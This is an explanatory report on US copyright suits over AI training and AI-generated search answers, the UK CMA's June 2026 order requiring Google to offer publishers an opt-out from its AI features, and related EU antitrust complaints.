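On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup in San Francisco held that training Anthropic's Claude models on copyrighted books was fair use, because Anthropic used the books to build models that generate new text. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. The plaintiffs, who were authors, had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if they had.

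Alsup soon certified a class of authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, as JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) reported. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The settlement is a poor guide to what Google might owe publishers because it paid for pirated books, whereas most publishers put their articles on the open web themselves.

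Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same court, ruled for Meta against 13 authors. But he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with those books, a theory known as market dilution. The authors lost because they had barely argued this theory and had no useful evidence for it. In a table of rulings, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the decision as "usually not fair use" and attributes the outcome to "poor lawyering".

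The authors later asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Contreras's July 2026 table lists a trial scheduled on other issues but no mid-case appeal on fair use. Anthropic had settled, so neither 2025 ruling had led to an appeals court decision by then.

A newspaper would struggle to show that a model had diluted its market, because training alone doesn't let the model report new events. The market dilution theory suits recipes, health advice and product guides better, so it helps Penske's lifestyle sites but is of little use to the *Helena World*.

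Alsup and Chhabria also refused to count lost fees for AI training licences as market harm. The Copyright Office would count them where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, and publishers can now cite their deals with AI companies as evidence of such a market. There is less disagreement on the first factor, where Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes a growing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative.

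### Cohere and substitutive summaries

Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic*, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in New York in February 2025. Cohere's models retrieve articles and base their answers on them. The publishers alleged that some answers repeated articles word for word and that others were "substitutive summaries", so close or complete that readers wouldn't need the original.

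Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that they only restated facts. She refused in November 2025, finding that the examples publishers cited went well beyond facts because some closely paraphrased an article and followed its organisation and style. She decided only that the claim could proceed. She did not rule on fair use, and Cohere can still argue that particular summaries copied nothing protected by copyright.

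Judge Sidney Stein, of the same court, had dismissed a similar claim that April. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, had complained about ChatGPT's bullet-point summaries of its articles, and Stein found that they differed too much from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure to infringe. The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because a summary that keeps an article's structure and much of its phrasing may infringe even if a list of its main points probably doesn't.

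AI Overviews will often be closer to a list of main points, because Google's model can draw on pages from several related searches and may take only a little from each. A publisher would do best to look for answers that closely follow one article, probably on narrow subjects that few other sites cover.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, the day before Mehta dismissed the Penske and Chegg cases, the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' copyright win against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

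To train its legal search tool, ROSS hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judicial opinions. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short editorial summaries of points of law. The lower court found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the appeals court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with their owner.

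ROSS never showed its users a headnote. It returned only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. So a company can lose a fair use case over training even when its product doesn't display the copied text. This ought to concern Google, which uses publishers' articles to answer questions that readers might otherwise take to the publishers' sites.

But ROSS's system was not generative, as Montgomery-Reeves pointed out, and ROSS had aimed it at one company's customers. Google can argue that its models do thousands of other things. The decision also binds only the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and publishers would more likely sue Google in New York or California.

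Interest groups disagree about *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, a sentence can't be copyrighted if there are only a few ways to express its idea. This matters to publishers because much news writing consists of short factual sentences. A court that protects a one-line summary of a legal rule might also protect a one-line summary of a product test.

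### News publishers against OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity

As of mid-November 2026, no court appears to have made a final fair use ruling on a news publisher's claims against these companies. The first will probably come from Stein, who is hearing the consolidated suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by *The New York Times*, the *Daily News*, Ziff Davis and others. In September both sides asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

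This case covers grounding as well as training. *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), from the AI copyright case tracker PayAuthors, summarises the publishers' argument that both uses serve the original purpose of news articles, which is to deliver news to readers. The publishers also say the defendants' own experts admit the models didn't need news content to learn to generalise. If Stein accepts that, OpenAI will find it harder to give the specific reason for copying that the Warhol decision calls for.

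OpenAI replies that training on articles was transformative and that its models almost never repeat them. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which is about one in 800,000. But most chats have nothing to do with news, and the count excludes close paraphrases like those at issue in Cohere. A publisher suing Google would want a similar sample of AI Overviews, because otherwise it could find only those that its own searches trigger.

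On 1 September the Justice Department sided with OpenAI on training. It argued that compulsory "paid licensing" would put US companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026)). The publishers asked Stein to give the statement no weight, arguing in part that it ignored the Copyright Office (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026)). But Sag (2026) explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the Department wants courts to judge training separately from any infringing outputs. Its position could therefore protect Google's models and leave AI Overviews open to challenge.

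The publishers also allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). A ruling that copies made for a search index can't be reused for AI without permission would be very useful against Google, which grounds its AI answers in its own index.

Perplexity's AI search engine resembles Google's AI Mode more than ChatGPT does. Dow Jones sued Perplexity in 2024, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the case at the end of August. *The New York Times* sued Perplexity in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) reports that the Times's complaint uses Perplexity's slogan "skip the links" as evidence that the company meant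 to replace the sites it reads. Google has been more careful and always describes its AI features as a way to discover websites.

### Suits against Google

Authors, book publishers and artists have brought most of the known US copyright suits against Google over AI. No news publisher appears to have sued Google for copyright infringement over AI Overviews or AI Mode.

| Case | Who sued | Subject | Stage |
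| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *In re Google Generative AI* (California, 2023) | Authors and visual artists | Copying works to train Gemini and other models | Class certification argued in February 2026; still undecided on 19 October |
| *Hachette v. Google* (New York, July 2026) | Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow | Copying and training for Gemini; removing copyright information | Google wants the case moved to California; argued 8 October, decision reserved |
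| *EVOX Productions v. Google* (California, 2026) | EVOX, which makes images of cars | AI copyright claims | Assigned to the judge in the 2023 case |
| *Carreyrou* (California) | Six authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou | Pirated books allegedly used to build AI models | Authors must sue Google separately from the other AI companies |
| *Millette v. Google* (California, 2024) | A YouTube creator | Use of videos for AI | Voluntarily dismissed |

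The 2023 case is the furthest along, but after three years Judge Eumi Lee has not decided whether it can proceed as a class action. Google has used its many existing licences as a defence. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that Lee struggled at the hearing to decide whether she could group thousands of claims when Google already had licences for content across its services, including Search. Google could make the same argument against news publishers, based on the licence terms that Helena and Emmerich complained about.

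Seven textbook authors have since asked to join, and Google and the existing plaintiffs' lawyers oppose letting them lead a group of their own (PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors* (2026)). Lee will hear that request on 6 January 2027.

Hachette and Cengage also tried to join Lee's case, then withdrew and sued in New York. Lee expressed concern about their filing a new suit "3,000 miles away", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*. Their suit may still move to California. A similar suit that Elsevier and other publishers brought against Meta in New York has already moved there, and Chhabria ruled that it is related to his earlier case (PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026)).

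Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) comes closest to web publishers' concerns. It accuses Google of downloading "web scrapes of virtually the entire internet", including pages behind paywalls, and lists Google Search among the products at issue. It also says that Gemini's outputs substitute for books. But all four of its legal claims concern copying, training and the removal of copyright information, so even a complete win would not directly decide whether Google may show a summary of a news article.

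### Fair use applied to AI search

The four factors point in different directions for training, grounding and display.

| Factor | Training | Grounding | Displaying a summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Favours Google for a general-purpose model, less so if the product competes | Leans towards publishers if the aim is to deliver an article's content | Depends on whether the summary leads readers to the article or replaces it |
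| Nature of the work | Favours Google for factual news, less for essays and criticism | Same | Same |
| Amount taken | Whole articles, which courts accept if the purpose requires it | Whole pages or long passages, mostly unseen by users | Usually little of the wording |
| Market effect | Dilution and lost licences, both disputed | Lost licences and same-day substitution | Lost readers, if protected expression drew them away |

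Google's copyright defense is strongest on the training of its models. Two judges have already accepted training general-purpose models as fair use, and a publisher relying on Ross would have to persuade a court that Google's models compete with the publisher's articles as directly as ROSS competed with Westlaw.

The law on grounding is much less settled. Google will rely on the Google Books decision, which allowed it to copy whole works to help people search them. It may also argue that it keeps any extra copy only for an instant, since the federal appeals court in New York held in 2008 that data held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds was too short-lived to count as a copy. But the Search index lasts far longer, and a court can approve using an index to find pages and still object to using it to write answers. A publisher could argue that the Warhol decision requires Google to justify each use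 separately.

To challenge the display of AI summaries, a publisher first has to find one that is similar enough to its article. If it finds one, its fair use argument is probably stronger here than anywhere else, because readers can get the article's own expression without visiting the site. Experimental evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks would support the publisher on the fourth fair use factor. But the polio example in Google Books limits the weight of that evidence, because a publisher can lose most of its readers to accurate restatements of its facts and still have no copyright claim.

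### Facts, short summaries and embedded images

Suppose SheKnows tests ten formulas and ranks them. If an AI Overview names only the top-ranked brand, it has probably taken too little to infringe. If it gives the whole ranking in the same order and closely rewords the reasons for each choice, SheKnows can claim that Google copied its selection and arrangement as well as its prose. By the same reasoning, a local paper has almost no copyright claim when Google takes one exclusive fact from a long investigation, even though that fact may be all that most people wanted.

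AI Overviews can also contain pictures, which a Fifth Circuit case may affect. Emmerich, the Mississippi publisher that lost to Google before Mehta in March, is suing the company behind the NewsBreak app for showing Emmerich's headlines, images and snippets. NewsBreak relies on the "server test" from the Ninth Circuit's 2007 thumbnails decision. Under that test, a website doesn't display a work in the copyright sense if it only embeds a file stored on somebody else's server.

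At the argument on 2 June 2026 the judges seemed willing to reject the server test, according to Bloomberg Law's *News App Copyright Appeal Has Court Doubting Embed Shield* (2026). One of them asked why Emmerich's position wouldn't also apply to Google's image results. Google filed a brief in the case. Rejecting the test would help publishers and photographers in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi whose pictures Google embeds. It would do little for claims over the text of AI Overviews, which the test never protected because Google generates and stores that text on its own computers.

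### Implied permission and the opt-out switch

Google could also argue that publishers who leave their sites open to Googlebot have agreed to let Google use their pages. The ruling against Blake Field supports this. But the judge in the Meltwater case held that a publisher doesn't license its articles merely by failing to block a crawler in robots.txt, because copyright law expects the copier to get permission. The news publishers suing OpenAI likewise argue that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they objected anyway through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

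Permission is also limited in scope. A publisher that let Googlebot crawl its site in 2015 agreed to be listed in search results, and nobody could reasonably read that as consent to AI Overviews nine years later.

The switch that Google began testing in June 2026 affects the defence differently depending on the publisher and the date:

- **Before June 2026** Google's argument is weak. Field could have refused caching and kept his listing, but publishers could refuse AI Overviews only by damaging theirs. The switch may even help them prove this, since it shows that Google was able to offer the choice.
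- **A publisher that has opted out** has expressly refused, so Google can hardly claim implied permission for any later summaries of its pages.
- **A publisher that knows about the switch and leaves its pages in** looks more like Field, and here the switch strengthens the defence.

That publisher could answer that it stayed in under pressure, because opting out would remove its links from AI answers but leave the answers at the top of the page. A judge might sympathise. Emmerich's lawyer made a related point in the Fifth Circuit when he compared NewsBreak to a burglar who blames the victim for having a bad lock. Still, a publisher that wants to keep its links and its copyright claim would be wise to object in writing, in its terms of use and directly to Google. The switch does not cover articles already used for training.

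Google successfully argued before Mehta that it had no agreement with publishers, which makes an implied licence defence slightly awkward. The two positions are not contradictory, because an owner can allow a use without getting anything in return. But courts generally let owners withdraw permission they gave for nothing, so Google's insistence that it owes publishers nothing in return should make it easier for them to withdraw theirs.

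### Damages for 1,000 articles

A publisher can claim statutory damages for copyright infringement without proving what it lost. A court normally awards between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. It can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the defendant had no reason to know it was infringing. The award covers all of a defendant's infringements of that work in the case, so a publisher can't collect separately for Google training on an article, grounding an answer in it and displaying a summary.

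If a publisher registered 1,000 articles in time and won on all of them, its damages would depend heavily on whether the court counted articles or registrations. Since 2024 the Copyright Office has let news websites register a month of updates together, so only 12 registrations might cover all 1,000 articles. The law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for damages.

| How the court counts | Ordinary minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if wilful |
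| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 separate articles | $750,000 | $30 million | $150 million |
| 12 monthly compilations | $9,000 | $360,000 | $1.8 million |

Courts disagree about when to count the parts separately. Many ask whether each part has its own economic value, but the New York appeals court looks more at how the owner published the works. That approach still helps a publisher whose articles went online one at a time. The publishers suing OpenAI have asked Stein to count by article. They are asserting 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If all of them qualified, the ordinary minimum damages would total $8.1 billion.

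A publisher can get statutory damages and legal fees only if it registers an article before the infringement begins or within three months of first publishing it. The three-month period matters most for news, because Google may copy a story within minutes. A publisher that misses it can still register later and sue, but only for its actual losses and whatever part of Google's profits came from the infringement. If a court valued a licence at, say, $50 an article, 1,000 articles would bring $50,000, which wouldn't pay for the expert witnesses.

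Registering old articles now probably won't solve the problem. Courts usually treat repeated infringements of the same kind as a single infringement that began with the first, so registration would still come too late for an article that Google was already summarising in 2025. But a small publisher could protect new articles for the price of one application a month.

Publishers that registered their work late may be able to get around the problem by suing over the removal of copyright information. Damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so 1,000 violations would be worth at least $2.5 million, and most courts don't require registration for these claims. But the publisher has to prove that Google removed the information knowing that this would help infringement or hide it. The news site Raw Story brought such a claim against OpenAI and lost in 2024 because it couldn't show a concrete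 injury, but it has appealed.

Publishers also have less time to bring copyright claims than antitrust claims. The limit is three years, counted separately for each infringement, so claims over the first AI Overviews shown to all US users will start to expire in May 2027. Some courts measure the three years from when the owner discovers the infringement, but a publisher that has complained publicly about AI Overviews since 2024 can't count on that.

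## The UK order of June 2026 and Google's opt-out switch

Helena and Emmerich had asked Judge Mehta for a way to leave Google's AI summaries without losing their place in search. British publishers got one from the CMA, which on 3 June 2026 ordered Google to let websites withhold their pages from its AI features. Google began testing its opt-out switch the same day and now offers it worldwide. The CMA did not require Google to pay for pages that websites don't withhold.

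### Why the CMA didn't have to prove a violation

The CMA acted under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which works in two stages. The CMA first decides whether a company has strategic market status, meaning substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. It gave Google that status in October 2025. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). When the CMA announced the order, it pointed out that the status does not imply that Google has acted anti-competitively.

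In the second stage, the CMA can impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for that company alone. This is more like regulating a utility than bringing a lawsuit. Each rule must promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It must also be one of the types listed in the Act, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aim.

One of the listed types covers a company that pushes customers to use one of its services alongside another. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which contains the order's legal text, uses this type to stop Google from requiring or incentivising publishers to take part in its AI services as well as its search engine. Penske had complained to Mehta about much the same conduct, but lost its main claim for lack of an agreement. The CMA needed neither an agreement nor proof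 that Google had shut out a rival.

The UK order applies to Google's future conduct, so it gives publishers no compensation for the summaries Google has already shown.

### Changes between January and June

The CMA published its proposal on 28 January 2026. It was concerned that publishers had too little choice about how Google's AI used their pages, too little information about that use, and poor attribution in the answers. The proposed controls would have covered grounding in search, and both training and grounding in other services, such as the Gemini app. They would not have covered fine-tuning of the models that generate AI Overviews.

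Publishers warned that if they withheld an article from grounding, Google might fine-tune a search model on it instead. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic. It also argued that some of these models help rank ordinary results, and might judge the relevance of a publisher's articles less accurately if they had never learned from them. Google later told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of further fine-tuning, at least for models that only write AI answers, and the CMA added fine-tuning to the order.

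Many respondents, including the BBC, Guardian Media Group and DMG Media, wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. The CMA thought this could work about as well as better controls but would cost more. Googlebot accounts for about half of all web crawling, according to one estimate the CMA cites, and a second crawler on that scale would put a small extra load on a very large number of sites. The CMA's better argument was that publishers would still have to trust Google, because it could pass pages between its systems internally and somebody would have to check that it didn't.

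### What Google has to do

The order protects anyone who publishes on the web, in any country, but it covers only what Google shows to people in the UK. A shop or a recipe blog has the same right to opt out as a news site, although *Google forced to allow news sites to opt out of AI scraping* (Chan, 2026) describes it as a right for news sites.

| Subject | Google's duty | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
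| Grounding | Let publishers withhold pages from AI Overviews, AI Mode, the Gemini app and Vertex AI | No separate choice for AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Training and fine-tuning | Keep withheld pages out of its models, inside and outside search | No duty to remove pages already added to the search models |
| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit pages clearly and accurately and give users a way to reach them | Google may also consider design and user experience |
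| Engagement data | Give each publisher its impressions, clicks and click-through rate in AI features | One combined figure for all AI features in search |
| Ranking | Not penalise publishers for opting out | Applies only outside the AI features |
| Compliance reports | Explain to the CMA how it has complied and how many publishers use the controls | The CMA decides how much Google must publish |

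The training duty addresses the gap in Google-Extended revealed in the US government's case. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google-Extended must also cover the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode. It remains the control for grounding in the Gemini app as well. A publisher that wants to refuse everything therefore needs both Google-Extended and the new switch.

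Google is not allowed to get around a publisher's refusal, for example by paying another company to crawl the site, but it may still take the same pages from open-source datasets that obtained them legally. Publishers objected that the legality of some of these datasets is disputed. The CMA answered that such datasets are open to everyone, which is true but doesn't help a publisher whose articles are already in one.

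The ranking rule depends on Google's purpose. Google can't use a ranking signal designed to push down sites that opt out, and those sites shouldn't lose their snippets. But the CMA accepts that Google may not be able to control every indirect effect on its ranking system. A publisher that fell from third place to sixth after opting out could not tell from outside whether Google had punished it, but it could complain to the CMA, which can demand internal documents. Google can still advertise the benefits of staying in and negotiate deals with publishers about their use of the controls.

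Attribution is the weakest of the duties. The CMA's draft guidance referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links, and the CMA dropped the phrase as too ambiguous. The CMA also dropped a plan to make Google publish figures on how often its AI answers are accurate, because rival AI companies would not have to publish theirs. Google must still explain how it checks accuracy.

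### Deadlines and penalties

Most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026, after Google had six months to comply. Google has nine months, until 3 March 2027, to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in search. The CMA saw no evidence for Google's argument that page-level controls would mean constantly recrawling pages, and it thought the controls mattered for sites that can't afford to withdraw all their pages. The order runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

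Google's first compliance report, covering the period up to 3 December, is due on 3 January 2027. The next is due on 3 July 2027, and Google will then report once a year. Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start, but Google called that disproportionate. The CMA decided it could rely on Google's reports for now and commission an outside expert later if it had doubts.

Under the 2024 Act, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching a conduct requirement without a reasonable excuse. For Google's parent, Alphabet, the maximum would be around $40 billion, though a first fine would almost certainly be far smaller. A publisher that loses money because of a breach can also sue for damages, which could matter more to a small publisher than a fine paid to the government.

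### How the switch works

The switch is in the settings of Search Console, a free Google service that gives site owners data and controls. According to Google's help page for the switch, *Search generative AI control*, every site is included unless its owner opts out.

If a site's owner opts out, Google stops using the site's pages to ground answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features, and removes links to the site from those features. Most pages drop out within one or two days, though some take longer because Google keeps stored copies. The old snippet settings could take months. Google says opting out does not affect ranking in the rest of search.

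The setting applies to the whole site by default, but an owner can register a folder, such as a newspaper's recipes section, as a separate property in Search Console and choose a different setting for it. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* that since October the owner of the main domain gets a notice when this happens. Separate properties seem to meet the order's requirement for folder-level control, but control over single pages is still to come.

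The switch has no effect on the Gemini app or on training. Google can still use an excluded page to run search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand the language people use in queries. Google also warns site owners on its help page that it can still write an answer very like their article if other sites cover the same subject.

Google first offered the switch to a limited number of UK site owners. It took effect on 17 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*, and some American owners noticed it in their accounts in July. By 31 August Google had released it to all sites worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*). The worldwide release goes further than the CMA required, but the order covers only what people in the UK see, so it would not stop Google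 from withdrawing the switch elsewhere.

Google's first reports on its AI features showed how often a site's links appeared, but not how often people clicked them. On 1 December, two days before the deadline, Google began adding clicks and click-through rates for sites worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). Publishers can see the general topics that led people to their links but not the individual queries, which Google withholds for privacy reasons.

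Google said at the same time that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall, so the other half evidently do not. A click-through rate also does not show how many people would have visited without the AI answer, which is what a publisher would most like to know.

### Opting out alone

Search Engine Land points out that when a publisher opts out, the AI answer still appears and only the list of sites eligible to appear in it changes. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* argues that a publisher that opted out alone would regain no traffic, and its links would go to competitors that stayed.

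A hypothetical recipe site gets 1,000,000 visits a month from Google Search. Of these, 700,000 come from searches with no AI Overview and 300,000 from searches that show one. Of the 300,000, 21,000 come from links inside the overviews and 279,000 from ordinary results.

The 21,000 visits are 7% of the 300,000, based on the share that came from citations in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If overviews disappeared from all of these searches, the 300,000 visits would grow to about 482,000 at the experiment's click rates (0.61 clicks per search without an overview, 0.38 with one).

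| Who opts out | What Google then does | Monthly visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Shows overviews as before | 1,000,000 |
| Only this site | Bases the overviews on other sites | 979,000 |
| This site and most competitors | Finds other sources and keeps every overview | 979,000 |
| This site and most competitors | Drops the overview from half of the searches | About 1,080,000 |
| Most competitors, but not this site | Drops half of the overviews and links to this site twice as often in the rest | About 1,101,000 |

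If the site opts out alone, it loses about 2% of its search visits and gets nothing in return. The loss could be smaller, because some people who would have clicked a link in the overview may scroll down to the site's ordinary listing. But it could be larger for a news publisher. Southern (2026), in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, reported that Google's Top Stories box had started to appear inside some AI Overviews, and a publisher might lose its place there too.

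If most competitors opt out too, the site comes out ahead if Google drops the overview from more than about a tenth of the searches. But Google might keep the overviews and build them from forums, government pages or the remaining recipe sites. No evidence yet shows how many sites would have to opt out before Google showed fewer overviews.

The last row of the table shows why a mass exit is unlikely to happen by itself. Every publisher would like the others to leave, but gets more visits by staying, whatever the others do. Publishers could agree to leave together, but an agreement among competitors to withhold supply might break competition law. A publisher with material that Google can't find elsewhere is in a better position, because leaving alone could make an answer worse or stop it from appearing.

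Real sites will differ from the invented one, particularly in how many of their searches show AI overviews. A publisher can get better figures by opting out one folder and comparing its traffic with that of a similar folder left in. This test would measure only the effect of one publisher opting out while others stay in.

The CMA gave foreign publishers the same rights as British ones, partly so that sites that opted out wouldn't lose traffic to rivals that couldn't, but it did nothing comparable about rivals that choose not to opt out.

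### Criticism from publishers, and Google's replies

Publishers' most common complaint is that they can't safely use the opt-out. In Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, Thomas Lue Lytzen of the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* said many would stay in because "they fear the unknown". That was in June, before Google released click data. Publishers can now use the data to count the visits they would give up by opting out, but not to find out what competitors will do.

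Some publishers also wanted separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A newspaper might feel it has to appear in AI Overviews, which sit at the top of the results page, but still want to stay out of AI Mode. Google told the CMA that the two were becoming one experience because users move between them during a search. The CMA accepted a single control, mainly to keep the choice simple. This probably suits Google better than publishers, since a publisher that refuses AI Mode now also gives up links in AI Overviews.

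Publishers also asked for separate controls over training and grounding. Google said this would allow free-riding, because a site could get traffic from AI answers while refusing to help train the models that generate them. That seems a fair point about incentives, although Google's controls inside search already separate the two uses. A site can refuse training through Google-Extended and leave the switch on.

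Google objected more broadly that the order could restrict it more heavily than its closest AI rivals. That is true, and the CMA intended it. OpenAI and Perplexity don't control a search engine that publishers depend on for readers.

### Payment on fair terms

In June 2025 the CMA planned to look at whether Google gives publishers fair terms, including payment, but in January 2026 it postponed that work. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, treats the delay as one sign that the regulator had become less ambitious. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed the work up. At a meeting described in the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*, one participant warned that if a publisher left, Google could replace it with a competitor.

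The CMA is waiting because the controls may lead Google to pay publishers without being ordered to. If publishers can withhold pages that Google wants, Google has a reason to offer money for them. The CMA will watch whether Google signs more deals, along with traffic and the use of the controls, before deciding whether to do more.

This reasoning is weakest for an ordinary publisher with many competitors. Threatening to leave gives a publisher little leverage if Google can replace it the same day and it would lose visits by leaving. Publishers also cannot expect another search engine to improve their position soon. The Knight-Georgetown Institute told the CMA that the regulator's proposed rules for Google, even taken together, were unlikely to bring new competitors into search (KGI, 2026).

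The CMA has not set a date for looking at payment again. In January it said it would wait 12 months to see what its first measures achieved, without saying when the 12 months would start. If they started the day the order took effect, they would end in December 2027. But in June the CMA said it would bring the work forward if necessary, citing Google's plans to build AI more deeply into search. It repeated this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, specifically mentioning "payment for content".

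Under the 2024 Act, the CMA could require fair and reasonable payment terms. If Google broke that requirement and other measures failed, the CMA could ask Google and the publishers each to name a price, and the CMA would then choose one of the two. Since an extreme offer would probably lose, both sides would have a reason to name a realistic price. But this would come at the end of a long process that the CMA has not started.

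### How many sites have opted out

Neither Google nor the CMA appears to have published a count of opt-outs by early December. The closest available evidence is a poll reported in Search Engine Land's *1/3rd of publishers say they will block Google Search AI generative features*. In it, 33.2% of respondents said they would block Google from using their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, 41.9% said they wouldn't and 24.9% weren't sure. They answered before the switch existed and before they could see how many clicks the AI features sent them, so the poll is a poor guide to what they have done since.

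Better figures should come from the compliance report due on 3 January 2027. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to include data on the use of each control, such as how many publishers have opted out and how many sites or pages are affected. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version of the report, but has not yet said whether the published document must include the opt-out numbers.

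## Complaints and copyright cases in the European Union

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode. To fine Google, the Commission would have to prove that it had broken the law, which the CMA did not have to do for its UK order. EU law also gives news publishers a separate right over online use of their articles, and the EU's highest court is now deciding how that right applies to AI answers.

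### The Commission's investigation

The Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the Commission in mid-2025, together with the British legal non-profit Foxglove and the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group backed by advertisers and publishers. They said publishers couldn't keep their articles out of AI Overviews without disappearing from Google's search results. They also asked for interim measures, temporary orders the Commission can make in urgent cases before it finishes investigating. The Commission rarely uses that power and does not seem to have used it here.

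The European Commission is examining whether Google bases its AI answers on publishers' content without compensating them appropriately, and whether publishers can refuse without losing access to Google Search, according to Storyboard18's *EU launches formal investigation into Google's alleged misuse* (2025). Sinico's *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (2025) reports that the investigation also covers videos people upload to YouTube.

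The Commission suspects that Google has imposed unfair terms and has also put rival AI developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to content (SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025)). The second suspicion is easier to support for YouTube, whose rules bar other companies from training models on its videos, than for web articles, which publishers can still license to OpenAI or anyone else.

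The European Publishers Council, which represents large media groups, filed another complaint in February 2026. Five French organisations announced their own on 29 October, three months after AI Overviews and AI Mode launched in France. They represent magazines, trade titles, independent news sites, other online publishers and digital marketing businesses. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they call themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to take part in an EU competition case. Their statement contains no traffic figures, and they haven't published the complaint, so outsiders can't yet judge what it adds to the evidence.

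By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have sent Google a statement of objections (its formal charges) or to have received a formal offer of commitments. Its last known step was to send publishers a questionnaire in July, with replies due by 28 August. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) says the Commission asked whether publishers would use Google's opt-out switch and what would influence their decision. It also asked about Google's plan, announced in May, to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode.

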